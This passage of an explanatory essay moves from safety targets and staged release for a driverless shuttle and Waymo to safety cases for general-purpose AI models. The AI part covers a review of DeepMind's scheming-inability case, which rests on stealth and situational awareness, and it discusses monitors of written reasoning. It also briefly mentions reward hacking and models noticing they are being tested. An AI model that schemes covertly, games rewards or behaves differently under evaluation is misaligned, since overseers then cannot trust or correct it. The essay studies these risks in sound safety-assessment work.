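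Ordinary injury statistics could mislead them, because drivers often brake before a collision, whereas a shuttle that has failed to detect someone keeps moving. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car stopped, then moved off and dragged the person 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A bumper that stops the shuttle on contact would make 0.02 easier to defend.

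The margin is small. With 97.5% confidence in each figure, which gives at least 95% overall, the upper bound on the miss rate rises to 7.4 in 100,000, and the chance that a miss causes an injury can be at most 0.027. To show that directly, the engineers would need about 135 simulated misses without an injury. A shuttle whose true figure was 0.02 would pass this test only about 1 time in 15, so they would need a longer test or a design whose true figure is clearly below 0.02.

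Pedestrians might also step out more readily in front of a vehicle moving at jogging pace. If the shuttle had to brake for someone every 50 km instead of every 100, the tolerable miss rate would fall to 1 in 20,000 and the evidence would no longer be enough.

The lower speed also does not resolve the doubt about wheelchair users. A detector that misses up to 45% of them could have produced the five successful encounters, so the engineers still have to run the separate tests.

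### A provisional target and a staged release

Passengers may not want a shuttle that takes up to three times as long between stops. If the council rejects the lower speed, it could accept a looser target for a limited time. At 30 km/h, the detector's upper bound corresponds to 12 pedestrian injuries per 100 million km, compared with 20 for human drivers and the council's target of 2. The council could set the temporary target at 15 to leave a margin for conditions the tests did not cover.

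One shuttle covers 50,000 km in a year and, if the injury rate is at its upper bound, would have about a 1 in 170 chance of injuring a pedestrian. At the same rate, twenty shuttles running for five years would cover 5 million km, with 0.6 expected injuries. The council can keep the expected harm small by capping the distance driven while the rate is uncertain, but the cap does not change the risk to each pedestrian who meets a shuttle.

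The first year would bring the engineers hardly any closer to the stricter target, because the shuttle has about 500 real encounters a year and they need another 250,000. The year would be more useful for discovering conditions that nobody thought to stage. The council would have to set an end date for the looser, provisional target and require staged tests to continue, or that target could become permanent.

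California has required stages by law since April 2026. A vehicle that travels below 25 mph must cover 10,000 miles with a test driver before it can run without one. Other light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles and heavy lorries 500,000. The shuttle would have about 160 braking encounters in 10,000 miles. If it missed none, the city could conclude with 95% confidence only that the miss rate was below about 1 in 50. Testing over these distances can expose gross faults, but the distances are far too short to confirm either of the council's targets.

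### How Waymo decides that a release is safe enough

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to determine whether an automated vehicle is ready. Waymo has written its own criteria, which Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, weak performance, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse |
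| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the system compares with a reference driver when other road users cause a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
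| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded vehicles |
| Rules of the road | How well the system obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations likely to cause serious injuries, and how often staff discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
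| Risk management | Whether staff resolve every risk above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | New dangers that appear in service |

Some of these criteria concern how the vehicle drives, and others concern whether staff have completed a process. Waymo sets a target for each one before an evaluation begins. Senior staff then weigh the results together rather than adding them into a single score. Favarò and colleagues think that risks this different can't yet be fully combined into one number. No criterion takes priority over the others, and failing one does not automatically block a release, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

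Within the company, each method has an owner who proposes targets and reports the results. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then approves the targets and decides whether to release the new software. The board can also limit the conditions in which the software runs, the speed of its rollout, the fleet's total mileage and the share of that mileage driven in each city. For example, if the software's performance is less certain in heavy rain, the board can allow fewer miles in a wet city.

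### What a self-set target can prove

Favarò and colleagues published Waymo's criteria but not its targets. Outsiders can use the list to ask another company why, for instance, it has no equivalent of "impeded progress", but they cannot tell from it how strict Waymo is.

Meeting a published target does not by itself show that the risk is tolerable, because a manufacturer cannot decide alone what society accepts. Suppose the shuttle's maker files a target of at most 1 miss in 1,000 with the city before testing, and then meets it. This shows the city only that the maker kept to its own target and did not choose it after seeing the results.

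If the company weighs the results informally, it might let a good crash forecast make up for poor compliance with traffic law without anyone outside knowing. But if all twelve criteria had fixed pass marks, a trivial failure could delay a release that would prevent injuries. A regulator could set minimum targets for the few criteria that matter most to other road users and leave the rest to the company's judgement. Favarò and colleagues expect industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks eventually, but only after they agree on what to measure.

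### Monitoring after release

Burton and McDermid want operators to define risk indicators before launch. Some concern the surroundings, such as the arrival of delivery robots on the loop. Others concern the vehicle, such as how often it flags an unfamiliar scene, or the staff who run it, such as how often they intervene. Ideally the indicators would give warning before anyone is hurt, but Burton and McDermid admit that engineers may recognise some of these signs only in hindsight.

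The operator also has to distinguish a real change from chance. The argument for the slow shuttle fails if the shuttle has to brake for people more often than about once per 60 km. Over 5,000 km the operator expects 50 such encounters, whereas one per 60 km would produce about 83. Suppose the operator investigates whenever the count reaches 65. Chance would cause a false alarm in about 1 of every 40 periods of 5,000 km, and a real rise to one per 60 km would trigger an investigation 98% of the time. Once the count reached 65, the operator could put an attendant on board until the engineers had found the cause.

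Somebody also needs the power to act if the operator does not. In the UK proposal that Burton and McDermid discuss, a separate in-use regulator would have this power. Before launch, the manufacturer would have to show an approval authority how its vehicle will follow road rules, avoid collisions that would be the vehicle's fault and handle the limits of its operating domain.

Burton and McDermid note that the approval stage does not directly address residual risk, which avoids having to estimate a very low accident rate in advance. But this also postpones the judgement on total risk until people are already exposed to it. For the shuttle, the council could openly accept or reject the provisional limit before launch and leave the in-use regulator to check it.

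The in-use regulator needs good data. Until the 2026 rules, the California DMV learned of stranded vehicles only from social media and news reports. Companies must now report these incidents, along with crashes, system failures and total mileage. They must report hard braking only for vehicles under a testing permit, and only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. The shuttle would not have to report hard braking on slower streets, so the council would need to write its own indicators into the permit.

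### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, a reduction of 82% (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). These figures imply roughly 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

Even 270 million miles of driving are not enough to show with 95% confidence that the council's target of a tenfold reduction has been met for crashes that injured pedestrians. The reduction is 93%, slightly more than the target, but this implies only six or seven such crashes, compared with about 94 for human drivers.

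An independent study supports the general picture. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. It compared Waymo's cars with average drivers, including impaired ones. Jacobs adds in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. These limitations make the exact percentage uncertain, but they probably don't explain a difference this large.

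The study covers the years before November 2025, when Waymo began taking passengers on freeways. In April 2026 Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the federal regulator, NHTSA. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, recalled the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

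The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 6 November a car also tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. The company said none of the closed-lane incidents had caused a collision or an injury.

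The crash record and the ban are consistent. Eleven incidents without an injury do not raise the injury rate, however dangerous they were. The risk also fell largely on construction workers, who are a small share of the people the cars pass. The DMV judged one specific danger, much as NHTSA does when it orders a recall, and a good average safety record was not enough to resolve that concern.

The DMV banned Waymo's cars only from freeways, and they still give more than half a million rides a week on other streets. This weakens the objection that the ban moves passengers into human-driven cars, which crash more often. The overall crash figure also doesn't measure how safe Waymo's cars are on freeways.

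Before April 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency vehicles in August 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. It can now reduce a company's fleet, hours or operational design domain, or require a person on board. This makes it easier to act before anyone is hurt. A ban on freeway driving is easy to enforce because a car can identify a freeway from its map. A ban on construction zones alone would have relied on the cars recognizing those zones, which they had failed to do.

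Waymo noticed the problem quickly each time, but its remedies did not last. Some of its cars also stopped for a school bus but set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). Waymo updated the software, but most of the violations that led NHTSA to open a new inquiry in November 2026 came after that update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Outsiders cannot tell whether the updates met targets that were too weak or passed tests that were too easy.

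The evidence for lifting a restriction should therefore be at least as good as the evidence for a first release. Suppose the shuttle used to enter one in every 20 closed streets it met. After an update, it would have to handle about 60 closures in a row correctly before the engineers could be 95% confident that it had improved at all. They cannot gather this evidence while the shuttle avoids closures, so it has to encounter them with a safety driver on board. Waymo is also continuing its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV will review the ban once the company provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

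### Whether to test on the public

Staged release makes people on the street part of a test they did not choose. A construction worker beside the road, unlike a passenger, cannot opt out. Shortly before Waymo's freeway service began, the California state senator Dave Cortese accused the company of "risking the ultimate tragedy" by expanding fast with little local control (Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the US transport safety board, wants driverless cars held to a higher standard before widespread use (CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025)).

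Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana says the company's cars are safer than human drivers, though not perfect. She believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were transparent about safety. Transparency would help people judge the risk, but companies can disclose a risk without asking people whether they accept it. Waymo has also not published the safety targets it uses.

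Two other replies are more persuasive. The first is that some dangers appear only in real traffic, so a city that waited for complete knowledge would never launch the shuttle. The second is that human drivers go on injuring people during any delay, but this applies to large fleets that are already known to be safer. Over the shuttle's first 50,000 km, human drivers would injure 0.01 pedestrians on average and the shuttle at most about 0.006, so the immediate gain is tiny. The city would be launching the shuttle mainly to learn from it, and should treat the first stage as an experiment on its residents.

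An experiment of this kind is easier to defend if nobody is worse off than with human drivers. The evidence so far suggests that pedestrians as a whole would not be worse off, but there is almost no evidence for wheelchair users, so the engineers should finish the tests for that group before the first stage begins. The city would also have to decide in advance what conditions would stop the experiment, publish the indicators, and still adopt any reasonably practicable safety measure, such as the £300 sunshade.

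The engineers can estimate how large the remaining risk is, and an assessor can judge whether their argument holds, but neither can accept the risk for the flower seller. Even if the shuttle were approved under national or UN rules, the council still wouldn't know whether people on this loop want it on these terms. In California, state agencies make such decisions, which gives companies one set of rules and spares each city from hiring its own experts, but leaves local people with less say.

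If the detector failed the wheelchair tests and no scanner or lower speed made up for it, the council would have good reason to refuse. Refusing would leave human drivers on the loop, with the risks they bring. But the council could reconsider when the engineers had a better detector, and until then wheelchair users would not bear a risk that nobody had managed to limit.

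## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

The shuttle's engineers at least know what the vehicle is for, where it will run and roughly how many pedestrians human drivers injure. The developer of a general-purpose AI model has no equivalent information, because the same model might draft a letter, write software for a bank or answer questions about a virus. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers rarely specify the context that a safety case for such a model would need.

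Developers train a general-purpose AI model to predict the next piece of text, then discover what it can do by testing it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that its behaviour depends on the wording of a request and the tools connected to the model. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not control when that model changes. Nobody has a baseline accident rate, such as injuries per million answers, and the catastrophes that most worry developers are too rare to supply one.

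### Capability thresholds as targets

Many developers therefore set thresholds for what a model can do instead of for the harm it causes. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, their safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

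Habli and colleagues set out the resulting argument in Goal Structuring Notation. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough. Habli and colleagues add a context box where the developer must define "unacceptable outcomes". A vague definition weakens the whole argument beneath it, as with "acceptably safe" in the shuttle's diagram.

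A capability threshold works like a validation target, but nobody has derived it from an acceptance criterion. Suppose 10 in 100 novices complete a simulated dangerous task without a model and 15 in 100 complete it with one. Evaluators can test whether chance could explain the difference. To judge whether the increase is tolerable, they would also need to know how many people might attempt the real task, what else would stop them and how much risk society accepts.

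*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI developers' thresholds with safety integrity levels, which industry standards usually support. Developers set their own thresholds under voluntary commitments, which they can revise. Nathan Calvin, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains that version 3 of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Thresholds also depend on accurate tests, and Open Philanthropy, a research funder, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were "not on track" for this role.

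### Comparison with an existing tool

A developer can instead argue that a model is no worse than what people use now. Lee and colleagues tried this on a system for scoring bids for government contracts. Two people normally score each bid independently. Lee and colleagues replaced one of them with GPT-4o and compared the two arrangements on 200 artificial bids. Nobody knew the correct scores, so the researchers measured how consistent the reviewers were. The inconsistency was 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person with the model.

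Lee and colleagues concluded that the new arrangement was no worse, and that its inconsistency rate met a separate limit of 5%. But that limit would have allowed a rate two-thirds higher than the human one. If each bid counted as a single yes-or-no result, the 95% upper bound on a rate of 2.8% would be above 5%, and the test would be inconclusive. Consistency is also a weak substitute for correctness, since two reviewers can agree on an unfair score.

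Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, mostly on safety cases for AI, and found that authors often claimed a system was "no worse than" another without saying whether the other system had been shown to be safe. Many also gave no numerical limit. Comparison is useful when the existing system has a known record, but a model that gives people a new ability may have no predecessor to compare it with.

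### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. It used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. This argument did not require DeepMind to prove that the model's aims were good, which would have been harder.

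*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked about one day a week for three months. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked the scope of the claims, modelled the system, identified routes to harm for itself, weighed the evidence and wrote three countercases. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the project and could comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

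The top claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm", but the safety case didn't define severe harm. In another paper, DeepMind described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and said that society, not the company, should set the threshold. The reviewers replied that until society does so, a developer must at least state what scale of harm its case covers. For their own work, they set the threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

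DeepMind is right that a company should not decide alone what other people must tolerate. But it could have given a figure to define the scope of its claim and left governments to decide whether that scope was enough.

The reviewers also challenged the idea that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. They cited the security company CrowdStrike's faulty software update, which crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. Their other example, a trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls below their threshold for severe harm. Neither accident involved scheming, but DeepMind's top claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had made the claim broad on purpose, because it expected human oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

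The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked the two abilities in DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in actual use.

DeepMind itself listed several defeaters and called them important, but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the residual risk, yet they found no estimate of that risk and no reason for accepting it. In their view, nobody can accept the residual risk of a safety case while its defeaters remain unmitigated.

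An estimate would have been hard to produce, and the reviewers declined to put numbers on the strength of the evidence because the inputs were too subjective. DeepMind could still have recorded, for each open doubt, how bad the result might be, what would reveal it, and why the company was willing to go ahead. An outsider could then have challenged the decision without a precise probability.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. This may be unfair if the case was meant as research, but the model's official documentation does cite it. They praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and its tests, and said the gaps reflected the state of the field.

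Timing is also a problem. DeepMind intended the case to cover immediate successors for up to four months, so a three-month review would use up most of that period even if it began on the first day. This review appeared almost a year after the case.

### Carrying over established safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers mostly base their safety arguments on tests of a finished model. Aircraft engineers test engines against bird strikes, but they also rely on decisions they made throughout the design to reduce danger. An AI developer working this way would keep a log of hazards from the start. The log might record what the training data contain about weapons, which safeguards the developer added later, how much risk remained after each step and who accepted it.

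This would have exposed the missing reasons in DeepMind's case, but it would not supply a target. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, that cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The reduction shows that the measure worked, but not that the remaining risk is tolerable. Feakins and colleagues name the lack of standards from which to derive safety requirements as one of the biggest difficulties.

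One proposal is to use ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") to decide when to stop reducing risk. Its proponents acknowledge that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem infinite. ALARP does not solve this, because if the harm has infinite value, no safety measure can cost too much and the developer could never justify stopping. Someone would first have to put a finite value on the harm or name a probability low enough to ignore.

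Habli and colleagues deal with the missing context by dividing the work. The model's developer argues that dangerous capabilities are absent or under control, whatever the model is used for. Whoever builds a product with the model then argues that the product is safe in its setting. An overarching ethical argument covers who benefits and who bears the risk. Making that argument could have exposed the problem of the shuttle's wheelchair users before any testing.

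Their sepsis example shows how a fixed setting gives a hospital a hazard to measure and a baseline for comparison. The researchers knew that sudden large changes in the dose of a vasopressor can harm patients, so they counted them. A learned system recommended such changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors treating the same patients. After a redesign, the figure fell to 8%. That is still nearly three times the doctors' rate, so somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable.

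### Adapting the safety case to discovered capabilities

Lee and colleagues focus more on what happens after training. When testers discover a new ability or failure, the developers investigate the cause, add a safeguard, test again and revise the safety case. Each updated model is compared with the previous version. Operators also monitor the model in use and reconsider the claim if a measurement crosses a preset limit. At most a tenth of the studies in their review connected claims to monitoring and decisions in this way.

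If a developer compares each version only with the last one and allows every update to be up to 5% worse, ten updates could make the model 63% worse without any of them failing the test. The developer should therefore also compare each version with a fixed baseline, such as the first version that an assessor approved.

Lee and colleagues describe a shift from justifying a system by its design to justifying it by its behaviour, almost the reverse of what Feakins and colleagues want. Their disagreement depends on how well developers can predict the effects of their decisions. An engineer can calculate how a thicker fan blade changes an engine's strength, but AI developers can't calculate in the same way which abilities a model will lose if they remove certain documents from its training data, so they have to test it. But tests reveal only what the testers thought to look for, and testers could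 use a record of development decisions to decide where to look.

Both approaches still depend on somebody setting a limit. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a system is acceptable because its risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. A critic could accept the score and still ask why the threshold was not 0.15.

### The dispute over perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that doesn't require anyone to list dangerous capabilities. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular tasks. They usually report its logarithm, called the loss:

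loss = −(1/N) × sum of ln(p)

N is the number of pieces in a test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each actual next piece. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

On OpenAI's code, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. Under his proposal, developers would not cross an agreed limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

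A loss limit is attractive because it could make developers pause before a dangerous ability appears, even one nobody has thought of, whereas a capability threshold covers only the dangers on its list.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well, can greatly increase its abilities without changing its pretraining loss.

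IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks on one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains the statistical method.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
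| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the measure and that a limit might push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended task. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pretraining had lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that the result is hard to interpret because models have become more aware of being tested.

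He prefers a mixture of measures. Developers would run benchmarks on fully trained models, test directly whether monitoring still works, and track how much AI speeds up their research. They would also host outside auditors and wait for a period before using a new model internally to build its successor.

The two men agree more than the exchange suggests, since Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and never proposed using it alone. They differ on whether a target should limit the pretrained model or the finished one. Pachocki regards later training as drawing out abilities the pretrained model already has. If so, a loss limit would cap those abilities in advance. But GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart at almost the same loss, so the limit would need a large margin for abilities that developers had not yet drawn out, and nobody knows how large. A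 benchmark on the finished model measures something closer to what users will get, but only after the developer has built the model, and it may not include the ability that matters.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the result depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into pieces. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 80, their losses per piece could be 0.8 and 1.0. Microsoft's AI chief also objects that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Measuring loss per character on a shared test text would remove much of this problem, if companies kept the text out of their training data.

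Neither a loss of 0.70 nor a particular capability score corresponds to a known amount of harm, so staying below such a limit could not show that a model is acceptably safe. The limit could still mark the point where developers must stop and present a safety case. Its exact position would then matter less than what they had to show before crossing it. Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date, and his proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Kaplan's outside auditors could do the verification, but they would need an agreed milestone.
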